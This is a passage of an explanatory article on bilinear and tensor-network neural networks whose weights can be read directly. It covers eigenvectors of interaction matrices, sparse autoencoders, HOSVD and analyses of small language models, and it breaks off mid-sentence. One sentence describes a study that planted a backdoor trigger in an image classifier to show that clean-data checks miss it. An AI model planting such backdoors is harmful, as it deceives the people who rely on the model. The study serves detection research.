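# Bilinear and tensor-network models whose weights can be read directly

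## Why neural network weights are hard to read, and what tensors offer

Bilinear and tensor-network models are neural networks that multiply where most networks apply an activation function. An ordinary network passes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then hold everything the network has learned.

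Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they would like to do this by reading the weights directly. The activation function makes this difficult in ordinary networks. A network built from products, however, computes a polynomial, whose coefficients can be arranged in a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of indices. Linear algebra has tools for decomposing such arrays.

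### What a ReLU does to a weight

Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that adds up the outputs of two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The weights on x₁ are 2 and −1. What does x₁ do to the output?

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First unit | Second unit | Output | Change in output if x₁ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| (5, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

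In a small network with two inputs, x₁ can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on x₂. Testing the inputs separately and adding the results doesn't work: (3, 0) gives 6 and (0, 1) gives 1, but (3, 1) gives 3, not 7. With two inputs, one can draw a map of the cases, but a layer with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units, and the layers after it add their own.

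Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the problem as circular. A ReLU layer's output equals its weighted sums multiplied by a mask of ones and zeros. The only general way to find the mask is to compute the sums for a particular input and see which are positive, so one has to run the layer to explain it. Sharkey calls this kind of computation "non-decomposable". This description applies to the general case, and particular ReLU networks may still contain parts that can be decomposed.

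Multiplying the two sums from the example, instead of applying a ReLU to each, gives −2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 3x₂². The effect of x₁ still depends on x₂, but through a coefficient, 5, that is the same for every input. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input element by element, so its outputs consist entirely of terms like these.

### Explaining from activations, explaining from weights

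Most current work gets around the ReLU by running the network on a dataset. Researchers record the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) and look for patterns in what makes a given unit or direction active. This works on any architecture, but the patterns they find depend on the dataset.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can give a misleading picture of what it represents. For neuron 221 in the language model BERT, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Across four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. Annotators also found patterns about as often for random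 directions (82% of sentence sets) as for neurons (80%). The sample was small and labelled by hand, but the results suggest that a tidy pattern in the top examples is weak evidence of what a neuron represents.

A dataset can also lack the inputs that activate a mechanism. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into a classifier of house-number photographs, so that it labels any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because none of them has the diamond.

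The main tool of activation-based work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rests on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE is a second model that researchers train on the network's activations. It approximates each activation vector as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a dictionary often 16 to 64 times larger than the vector and nearly all the coefficients z are zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Researchers dispute whether the resulting features are the network's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations from known features. In their more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of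 the true features. On a real language model, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90).

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that even a good dictionary of features describes which features are present, but not how the weights form them or what those features do downstream.

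Weight-based interpretability explains a model from its parameters, without running it on data. In principle, it covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. But different weights can compute exactly the same function, so a difference between two sets of weights may not reflect any difference in what they compute. The weights alone also don't show which parts of the model real inputs ever activate.

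A middle way is to keep the ordinary architecture and split its weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for the weight matrices of a standard language model with 67 million parameters. They optimised the pieces so that only a few matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others does little harm to the output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to single weight matrices in larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. Both methods learn the pieces by running the model on text, and Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens. The researchers' reason is that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which decomposition matches what the model does in practice. Anyone proposing a method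 that uses only the weights has to answer this objection.

### Tensors, rank and spectra in small numbers

A vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. The number of indices is the tensor's order. Contraction joins two tensors along a shared index, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, as in ordinary matrix multiplication. Below is a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor, written as two slices. Contracting its first index with the vector (1, 2) means taking the first slice once and the second slice twice:

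```
slice 1     slice 2     result M
1  0        2  2        5  4
0  1        2  2        4  5
```

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. Slice 2 has rank one because it is the outer product of (2, 2) and (1, 1), so each entry is an entry of the first vector times an entry of the second. M has rank two but is close to a rank-one matrix.

Its eigenvectors show this. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. M sends (1, 1) to (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. We can choose perpendicular eigenvectors for any symmetric matrix, and the matrix is then a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each eigenvector. Dropping the smaller piece of M leaves a matrix with 4.5 in every entry.

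Singular value decomposition (SVD) does the same for matrices that are not symmetric, or not even square, by pairing each input direction with an output direction. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) passes the second input to the first output with strength 3, and the first input to the second output with strength 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Keeping only the k largest singular values and their directions gives the closest matrix of rank k.

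"Closest" here means that the difference between the two matrices has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Frobenius norm of M is √82, or about 9.06. The singular values give the same number, since 9² + 1² = 82. The rank-one version of M differs from M by a matrix of norm 1, so the error is about 11% of M's norm.

Effective dimension counts how many directions matter. It is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. For singular values of 9 and 1 it is 100/82, or about 1.2, and for two equal values it is 2. A long tail of small values inflates it. One value of 10 followed by a hundred values of 0.1 gives about 4, although the first value accounts for 99% of the squared norm.

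None of these quantities involves data, so an approximation that looks accurate from the weights can fail on the inputs the network actually receives. Suppose every input has the form (a, −a). These inputs have no component along the direction with eigenvalue 9, which is the only direction the rank-one approximation of M keeps. The approximation therefore outputs zero for all of them, although its error appeared to be only 11%.

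### Tensor networks

A tensor with eight entries is easy to store, but the number of entries grows exponentially with the tensor's order. A tensor with 50 indices of size two would take up 9 petabytes (Grasedyck, Kressner and Tobler, 2013, *A literature survey of low-rank tensor approximation techniques*).

A tensor network represents a large tensor as many small tensors joined along shared indices, called bonds. The size of a bond is its bond dimension. The simplest network is a chain called a tensor train, which has one small tensor for each index of the large one. If the large tensor has 50 indices that each take two values, every entry is a product of 50 small matrices. With a bond dimension of 10, the chain needs 9,640 numbers instead of about 10¹⁵.

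The chain saves space only when the big tensor has low rank across every cut. Cutting the chain at any bond splits the indices into two groups. With the left-hand indices as rows and the right-hand ones as columns, the big tensor becomes a matrix whose rank can't exceed the bond dimension at that cut. Most tensors have ranks far too high for small bonds. An arbitrary tensor with 50 indices of size 2 needs a middle bond of size 2²⁵, about 34 million, and then the network saves nothing.

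Grasedyck and colleagues explain that for tensor networks shaped like chains or trees, a best approximation with given bond dimensions always exists, and SVDs at the bonds come provably close to it. Networks with loops don't in general offer that guarantee, and neither does the older CP decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one tensors.

The point about trees applies to a stack of multiplicative layers because the stack unfolds into a tree. Each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three layers reach degree 8. With 256 inputs, the full tensor would hold 256⁸ coefficients for each output, roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The three layers' own tensors, each 256 × 256 × 256, specify the same function with about 50 million numbers, because every branch at a given level of the tree reuses the same layer. Many quantities of interest can be computed directly from the layer tensors.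 For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two deep networks by working through them layer by layer, without building the full tensor.

### From physics to deep learning

Tensor networks come from quantum physics, where the state of a system of N particles is a tensor with N indices. The usual diagrams, with boxes for tensors and lines for indices, go back to Roger Penrose. Chains of tensors, called matrix-product states, became the standard way to simulate one-dimensional quantum systems. They have a history of roughly three decades, according to *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (Misguich, 2026). They work well because the low-energy states of many such systems have little entanglement, or quantum correlation between parts. They are still impractical for highly entangled states, which need a bond dimension that grows exponentially with the size of the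 system.

Numerical analysts later proposed the same chain under the name "tensor train" and used it, along with trees, to solve equations in many variables. A separate line of work compresses the weight matrices of ordinary networks by reshaping them into higher-order tensors. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) reviews and defends this approach. It usually keeps the activation functions, so it does not solve the problem of the ReLU.

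Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) connected tensor decompositions to the theory of deep learning in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*. They studied convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but replaced the usual nonlinearities after the first layer with products. Such a network with one hidden layer corresponds to a CP decomposition, and a deep network corresponds to a tree-structured one. They proved that almost every function computed by a deep network of polynomial size needs a shallow network of exponential size even to approximate it. A follow-up, *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017), adapts the mathematics to networks with ReLUs.

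These theorems concern what a network can express, so they give no reason to expect a trained network to use only a few of the directions its bonds allow. If it does, that structure must come from training on real data, and the only way to check is to examine trained weights.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) examined stacks of bilinear layers that they call χ-nets. They claim that multilinear networks, whose output is linear in each copy of the input taken separately, retain "equal accuracy" compared with ordinary ones, and that the trained weights contain low-rank structure that a person can read. The first claim can be tested by measuring accuracy. The second is harder to establish because low-rank weights are not necessarily readable. A matrix can have an effective dimension of 1.2 while its one important direction looks like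 noise. A direction that dominates the weights may also do little on the inputs that the network actually receives, as with the inputs of the form (a, −a).

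## The bilinear layer and the eigenvectors of its weights

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP processes each position separately. Current models usually build their MLPs from gated linear units (GLUs). A GLU computes two linear maps of the same input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results element by element. The original GLU used a sigmoid, which returns numbers between 0 and 1, so each one acts as a gate that lets through a fraction of the number it multiplies.

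A bilinear layer is a GLU without the gate function:

y = P(Wx ⊙ Vx)

The matrices W and V have one row for each hidden unit, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and P mixes the products into the outputs. Hidden unit a, with rows wₐ and vₐ, computes (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), the product of two weighted sums. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces the layer to the inventors of the GLU, Dauphin and colleagues, who suggested leaving out the sigmoid and credited the idea to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton. Language models with bilinear layers are nearly as accurate as those with gated layers.

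Leaving out the gate function makes the outputs polynomials. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that we can also stack the three weight matrices of an ordinary GLU into a third-order array. But one index of that array only records which matrix a number came from and isn't used in the computation. The survey adds that deployed models still use the gated versions, so anyone who wants a bilinear model generally has to train one.

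### Where the idea came from

In 2023, Sharkey proposed studying bilinear layers for interpretability. These layers replace the mask of a ReLU layer with Wx, which, unlike the mask, is a linear function of the input.

Suppose the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of two features, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Multiplying out gives four terms: d₁ with itself, d₂ with itself, and d₁ with d₂ in either order. With more features there are more pairs, but no term involves more than two features. Sharkey calls such a layer "additively pairwise nonlinear" and contrasts it with the general ReLU layer, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others together.

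The note also extends an existing algebraic description of transformers, which had covered only models without MLPs. In a one-layer transformer, the input to each factor of the product is the current token plus what the attention heads add from other tokens. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of interactions between the token and itself, between the token and a head's contribution, and between two heads' contributions. The whole transformer is still not a polynomial, because the attention pattern contains a softmax.

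Sharkey suggested decomposing the layer's tensor or looking at its largest coefficients, but did no experiments. A year later, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg introduced the eigenvector method in a workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), and tried it on small image and language models. The longer paper by Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, set out the three analyses described below.

### From two weight matrices to one interaction matrix

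Take one direction u in the output space. In a digit classifier, u could be the direction that gives the score for the digit 3. Writing c for Pᵀu, the output along u is

u·y = Σₐ cₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀ(Σₐ cₐwₐvₐᵀ)x

The matrix in brackets holds a coefficient for every ordered pair of inputs. It also holds something irrelevant, which shows up in the product (2x₁ − 3x₂)(x₂ − x₁) = −2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 3x₂². Here w = (2, −3) and v = (−1, 1):

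```
w vᵀ            symmetric part     antisymmetric part
-2    2         -2     2.5          0    -0.5
 3   -3          2.5  -3            0.5   0
```

The polynomial has a coefficient of 5 for x₁x₂, which wvᵀ splits into 2 and 3. Swapping w and v would split it into 3 and 2. The split does not affect the output, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. Symmetrisation, which means averaging the matrix with its transpose, puts 2.5 in both places. The antisymmetric remainder contributes −0.5x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂x₁, which is zero for every input. More generally, if Aᵀ = −A, then xᵀAx is zero for every x, because transposing a single number leaves it unchanged, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx.

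The interaction matrix for u is the symmetric part:

Q = ½ Σₐ cₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ), so that u·y = xᵀQx

The diagonal entries of Q are the coefficients of the squares, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of a product. Q is also the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the output) up to a factor of two, as *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes it. Stacking one such matrix for each output dimension gives the third-order tensor B of the whole layer.

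Symmetrisation disposes of a problem that weight-based methods face in general, namely that different weights can compute the same function. Doubling w and halving v changes the weights but leaves Q alone, and so does swapping them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that two bilinear layers with equal symmetric parts compute the same polynomial. The converse is also true, as textbooks such as *Course of linear algebra and multidimensional geometry* explain: the values of a quadratic function determine its symmetric matrix. If q(x) is the output along u, and eᵢ is the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then

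Qᵢⱼ = ½[q(eᵢ + eⱼ) − q(eᵢ) − q(eⱼ)]

In the example, q(1, 1) = 0, q(1, 0) = −2 and q(0, 1) = −3, which gives 2.5 again. So for a single layer, Q depends only on the function, and someone could recover it just by querying the layer. Deep stacks have further symmetries, which averaging one layer at a time doesn't remove.

### What one multiplication looks like

The simplest useful computation is the product x₁x₂. One hidden unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes it, and its interaction matrix is

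```
0     0.5
0.5   0
```

This matrix sends (1, 1) to (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue +½. It sends (1, −1) to (−½, ½), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. Scaled to length one, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the product becomes a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Term for (1, 1)/√2 | Term for (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
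|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

In the third row, the single active input drives both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would conclude that x₁ alone raises the output, and would miss that the layer computes something closer to a logical AND. A multiplication appears in the spectrum as a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs, so it makes sense to read the pair together.

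The two eigenvalues don't have to be the same size. For any hidden unit with vectors w and v, they are

½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|)

and the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of w and v after scaling both to length one. Since w·v can't exceed |w||v| in size, one eigenvalue is positive or zero and the other is negative or zero. They are equal and opposite only if w and v are perpendicular, as they are for x₁x₂. For (2x₁ − 3x₂)(x₂ − x₁), w·v is −5 and |w||v| is about 5.10, which gives eigenvalues of 0.05 and −5.05. The two factors point in nearly opposite directions, so their product is almost a negative square. If w and v are exactly parallel, the unit computes a square, and only one nonzero eigenvalue is left.

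A hidden unit therefore contributes a matrix of rank at most two, and h hidden units give an interaction matrix of rank at most 2h. This limit rarely matters in practice. Each bilinear layer in a small language model trained by Pearce and colleagues has 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, which puts the limit at 4,096. But a 512 × 512 matrix can't have a rank above 512, so the architecture wouldn't explain low rank in such a model's interaction matrices.

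The eigenvalue pairs from separate hidden units can also merge when we add the units' outputs. For example, two units that compute x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ sum to x₁(x₂ + x₃), whose matrix has only one pair of nonzero eigenvalues, about ±0.71. The spectrum describes the function that the units compute together, so we generally can't match eigenvectors to individual units.

In layers with few hidden units, adding the units' matrices together keeps the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues equal. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proved this for attention heads, which score pairs of tokens with a matrix that is the sum of n products wvᵀ. If the 2n vectors are linearly independent, the symmetric part of the matrix has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in fourteen language models and found no exceptions. The same algebra applies to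 a bilinear layer, because each coefficient cₐ can be absorbed into wₐ, but the vectors can be independent only if the layer has at least twice as many inputs as hidden units.

By the theorem, half of the nonzero eigenvalues of a head like those in GPT-2 must be negative, whatever the head has learned, so a roughly even count of signs is weak evidence about what training did. This applies to an earlier analysis by Migliarini, which found 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they explained why the head suppresses certain tokens. The sizes of the eigenvalues and their eigenvectors can still carry information about training.

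### Biases add linear and constant terms

Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, and doubling the input always quadruples the output. It can't make an output rise in proportion to a single feature. Pearce and colleagues report that this hasn't been a problem in realistic tasks, but that it matters in some toy ones. Adding biases b and c restores the missing terms:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

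The right-hand side has a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. In an ordinary layer, a bias adds a constant to the weighted sum. Here, each bias also multiplies the other branch, which produces the linear part.

The matrix method needs only a small change, which is to append a 1 to the input and treat the biases as an extra column of weights. For the unit (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 3) = x₁x₂ + 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 6, the enlarged interaction matrix is

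```
        x1     x2     1
x1      0      0.5    1.5
x2      0.5    0      1
1       1.5    1      6
```

The quadratic part is in the upper left of the matrix, half of each linear coefficient is in the border, and the constant is in the corner. Each eigenvector now has an extra entry t and contributes λ(v·x + t)². This entry shifts where the square is zero, which makes it possible to compare an input with a threshold. But it also spreads the linear and constant parts over several eigenvectors, so they no longer appear as separate items in the ranked list.

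A model that can express a threshold may not learn one in training. In a task that required classifying whether an image was similar enough to a target, Pearce and colleagues found that models without biases substituted quadratic quantities that happened to stay roughly constant in the training data, and these generalised poorly. Biases helped greatly in that task, though the researchers say training often fails to use them even when available.

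### Three ways to take the layer apart

How one decomposes the tensor depends on which directions already have a meaning. Pearce and colleagues give a method for each case.

Sparse autoencoders can supply features for both the layer's input and its output. The input is then approximately z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where each f is a dictionary direction and each z is its coefficient. For an output feature with interaction matrix Q, fᵢᵀQfⱼ measures how strongly input features i and j act on it together. The output feature's value is approximately the sum of zᵢzⱼfᵢᵀQfⱼ over all i and j.

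This is a change of basis, which can make the same function look very different. In the original coordinates, x₁x₂ is purely an interaction between two inputs. If z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates along the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), then x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂, so the function becomes z₁² − z₂², which has no interaction between the features.

Sparsity keeps the number of contributing feature pairs manageable. The autoencoders for the small language model had 2,048 features, of which 30 were active at a time. There are about 2.1 million possible pairs, counting each feature paired with itself, but only 465 contribute on any one input. On the output side, the researchers compute how active each feature is by using the autoencoder's encoder directions and then applying its activation function.

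The interactions between the chosen directions are computed directly from the weights, but the directions come from data. The feature interactions also omit the part of each activation that an autoencoder leaves unexplained. Any doubts about whether the dictionary contains the network's real features apply to this analysis too.

**Only the outputs known.** This is the case the eigenvectors are for. We choose an output direction u, contract it with the tensor to get Q, and compute the eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ. The output along u is then

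u·y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term involves only one eigenvector, so there are no cross terms. The k terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the best rank-k approximation of Q.

In a shallow classifier, the natural choices for u are the directions that the final layer uses to score the classes. For digits, the resulting eigenvectors often look like strokes or whole numerals. In deeper models, a middle layer's output has no directions tied to classes, so Pearce and colleagues use features from sparse autoencoders instead. The eigendecomposition still uses only weights, but the choice of u then depends on the dataset used to train the autoencoders.

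We can also take u to be a difference between two outputs, because the interaction matrix of a difference is the difference of the interaction matrices. This is often more useful than studying a single output, because a softmax computes probabilities only from the differences between scores, so anything that raises all scores equally has no effect. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues looked for what makes a model of children's stories predict the word "swim", and the first eigenvectors they got responded to grammar that would suit any verb. After they subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", most of the eigenvectors responded to contexts specific to swimming.

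The same paper applies the method to models with more than one bilinear layer by working backward from the last layer. Each eigenvector of a layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, and each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, so their number multiplies at every step. With two layers of width 300, a single class can have 300 × 300 = 90,000 eigenvectors in the first layer, and the researchers don't expect this version to scale.

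When neither the input directions nor the output directions are known, higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Sharkey had suggested, can find the output directions as well. Pearce and colleagues use a version that flattens the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output dimension and a column for each pair of inputs. An ordinary SVD of this matrix gives a ranked list of output directions, each paired with a symmetric interaction matrix and a singular value that measures the pair's strength. Each interaction matrix has its own eigenvectors.

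Take a layer with two outputs, x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂. Flattened, it is

```
        x1x1   x1x2   x2x1   x2x2
y1      0      0.5    0.5    0
y2      0      1      1      0
```

The rows are proportional, so there is only one nonzero singular value, about 1.58, and its output direction is (1, 2)/√5. Decomposing each output separately would have given the same eigenvectors twice, without showing that both outputs share one computation.

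On a digit classifier, the strongest output direction that Pearce and colleagues found with HOSVD separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, especially 5. They didn't find the HOSVD results easier to interpret than those for individual digits. They expect the method to be more useful for models with many outputs, but it also requires more computation there. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the flattened matrix has 134 million entries.

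### What is exact

Together, all the eigenvectors reproduce the layer's output along u for every possible input, apart from rounding, whereas sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error. Reproducing the entire layer requires interaction matrices for enough output directions to span the output space. If these directions overlap, Pearce and colleagues combine the matrices using a pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, to avoid double counting.

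Truncation makes the output approximate, but the error is bounded. If the dropped eigenvalues have absolute value at most μ, the output changes by at most μ|x|². For example, with μ = 0.1 and an input of length 3, the change is at most 0.9. Pearce and colleagues suggest this could lead to safety guarantees, because the weights left out of an explanation could be used to prove a limit on their effect. The limit would also apply to unfamiliar inputs. But a bound of 0.9 is of little use if the outputs that decide between two classes differ by 0.2.

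Every symmetric matrix has an exact eigendecomposition, even a random one, so exactness is no evidence that the model has learned anything readable. A spectrum that falls off much faster than a random matrix's would be informative. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix with random Gaussian entries follow a semicircular distribution, which implies an effective dimension of about 72% of the maximum, or roughly 369 for a 512 × 512 matrix. An interaction matrix of that size with an effective dimension of 10 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, whereas one with an effective dimension of 350 would look much like noise.

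### What isn't guaranteed

A single eigenvector can respond to two unrelated patterns. Its contribution is λ(v·x)², which stays the same if the sign of v or of the input x is flipped. An input that matches either the positive or the negative entries of v gets a strong response, but one that matches both gets a weak response because the two matches cancel before squaring. In the workshop paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 has a 1 with one slant in its positive entries and a 1 with a different slant in its negative entries.

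Sparse inputs probably make this worse. Pearce and colleagues imagine a set of images in which each digit occupies only one quadrant. Patterns in different quadrants would never appear together, so one eigenvector could hold a pattern for each quadrant without interference. Language is similarly sparse, since any passage contains only a small part of the vocabulary.

The eigenvectors may also not be unique. The matrix for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has the eigenvalue ½ twice, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. Any unit-length combination of these two, such as (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Nothing in the matrix distinguishes the pair that keeps the two products separate, so a program that computes eigenvectors may return a pair that mixes them.

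Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Consider a matrix with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 turns its eigenvectors by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same change turns them by about half a degree. Two training runs could therefore learn nearly the same function but have quite different eigenvectors wherever eigenvalues are close together. The plane that two such eigenvectors span is much more stable, provided the other eigenvalues are well separated from these two. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related setting, where the input subspaces that the autoencoders recover are stable although the individual directions differ. When several eigenvalues are similar, it's safer to interpret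 the subspace their eigenvectors span than to interpret each eigenvector separately.

### How right angles distort features

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular. The features that a model uses might not be, and then the decomposition returns something else. Suppose a layer computes (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both features have length one and the same strength, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The interaction matrix is

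```
1.36   0.48
0.48   0.64
```

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors of approximately (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first eigenvector points along f₁ + f₂ and the second along f₁ − f₂, so neither original feature is itself an eigenvector. Dropping the second, weaker component would leave a model that responds identically to f₁ and f₂.

The output is still exactly right, so the error is hard to notice from the decomposition alone. The matrix also contains no evidence that f₁ and f₂ are the true features, because a layer built from the two eigenvectors, with strengths 1.6 and 0.4, computes the same function. Preferring f₁ and f₂ requires an outside reason, such as evidence that real inputs tend to contain one or the other.

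Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the input by the numbers f₁·x and f₂·x, the function above is a sum of two plain squares, and both eigenvalues are 1. By Sylvester's law of inertia, which O'Desky recalls, a change of coordinates preserves the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, but not their sizes. The function therefore determines its interaction matrix only for fixed input coordinates. Inside a network those coordinates are partly arbitrary, since an earlier layer could stretch one of them while this layer's weights compensate. In the image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, the eigenvectors are perpendicular in the space of the embedding, a linear layer before the bilinear one, but generally don't stay perpendicular when translated back into pixels.

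*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training may learn perpendicular directions separately. It analyses an idealised training process that pulls Q towards a target matrix. If Q starts small and aligned with the target's singular directions, the strength of each direction approaches its target value without affecting the others. But the loss in this analysis compares matrices directly, whereas real training compares outputs on data. The directions are also perpendicular by construction. If the target were the matrix above, they would be the blend and the contrast, so the result doesn't show that eigenvectors recover overlapping features.

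The distortion should matter most when many eigenvalues are large. If one eigenvalue dominates, its eigenvector has no other strong ones to be perpendicular to, whereas if fifty are of similar size, each of their eigenvectors must be perpendicular to the other forty-nine. An interaction matrix with 512 inputs also has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and the network may use more features than that. Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the bilinear tensor itself, which would allow the directions to overlap.

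## What low-rank weights explain in language models

A language model outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. If it has only one layer, we can treat it like a digit classifier, with one interaction matrix per token. In deeper models, the output directions come from sparse autoencoders.

### Reading a one-layer model

For their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 22 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They left out biases and normalisation, which makes the algebra exact. This lets us write out the interactions that Sharkey described. Suppose the current token has the embedding b, and one head attends with strength α to an earlier token with embedding a and transforms it with the matrix M. If Q is the interaction matrix for some next token, the MLP adds this to that token's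 score:

(b + αMa)ᵀQ(b + αMa) = bᵀQb + 2α(Ma)ᵀQb + α²(Ma)ᵀQ(Ma)

The first term depends only on the current token, so it contributes to the model's bigrams, which are predictions of the next token from the current one. The second combines an earlier token with the current one to predict the next token, a pattern called a skip-trigram. The third depends only on earlier context.

Everything here except α comes from the weights. The researchers fixed the quotation mark as the next token and ranked the skip-trigrams by weight. In one head, 99 of the top 100 had the same form: a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", then a comma or colon. Several other heads handle closing quotation marks. The bigrams were less clean, and some strange ones had high values, possibly because of noise or the low rank of the interaction matrices. We also can't read from the weights how often a head attends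 from a comma back to a verb, since α depends on the input.

With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, there are about 69 billion possible triples, so the researchers also tried eigenvectors as a summary. In the "swim" example, one positive eigenvector responds to stories about aquatic animals. A negative one responds to water people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The largest positive eigenvector responds both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, the latter perhaps because "swim" begins "swimsuit".

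Another strong negative eigenvector lowers the score for "swim" in contexts full of swimming words. The researchers found similar eigenvectors for other tokens, and suspect they cancel cruder predictions that attention has already made.

Although the eigenvectors come from the weights, their descriptions are based on the text that activates them most. Such examples can mislead, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed for neurons in BERT.

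### Three deeper models

In the longer paper, Pearce and colleagues studied three transformers with ordinary attention and bilinear MLPs:

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 6 | 33 million | about 2 billion tokens of children's stories |
| Smaller FineWeb model | 12 | 162 million | about 32 billion tokens from web pages |
| Larger FineWeb model | 16 | 335 million | about 32 billion tokens from web pages |

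They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering and leaving an MLP. These autoencoders keep only the 30 largest feature scores for each token and set the rest to zero. With an output feature's encoder direction as u, the top two eigenvectors give the approximation

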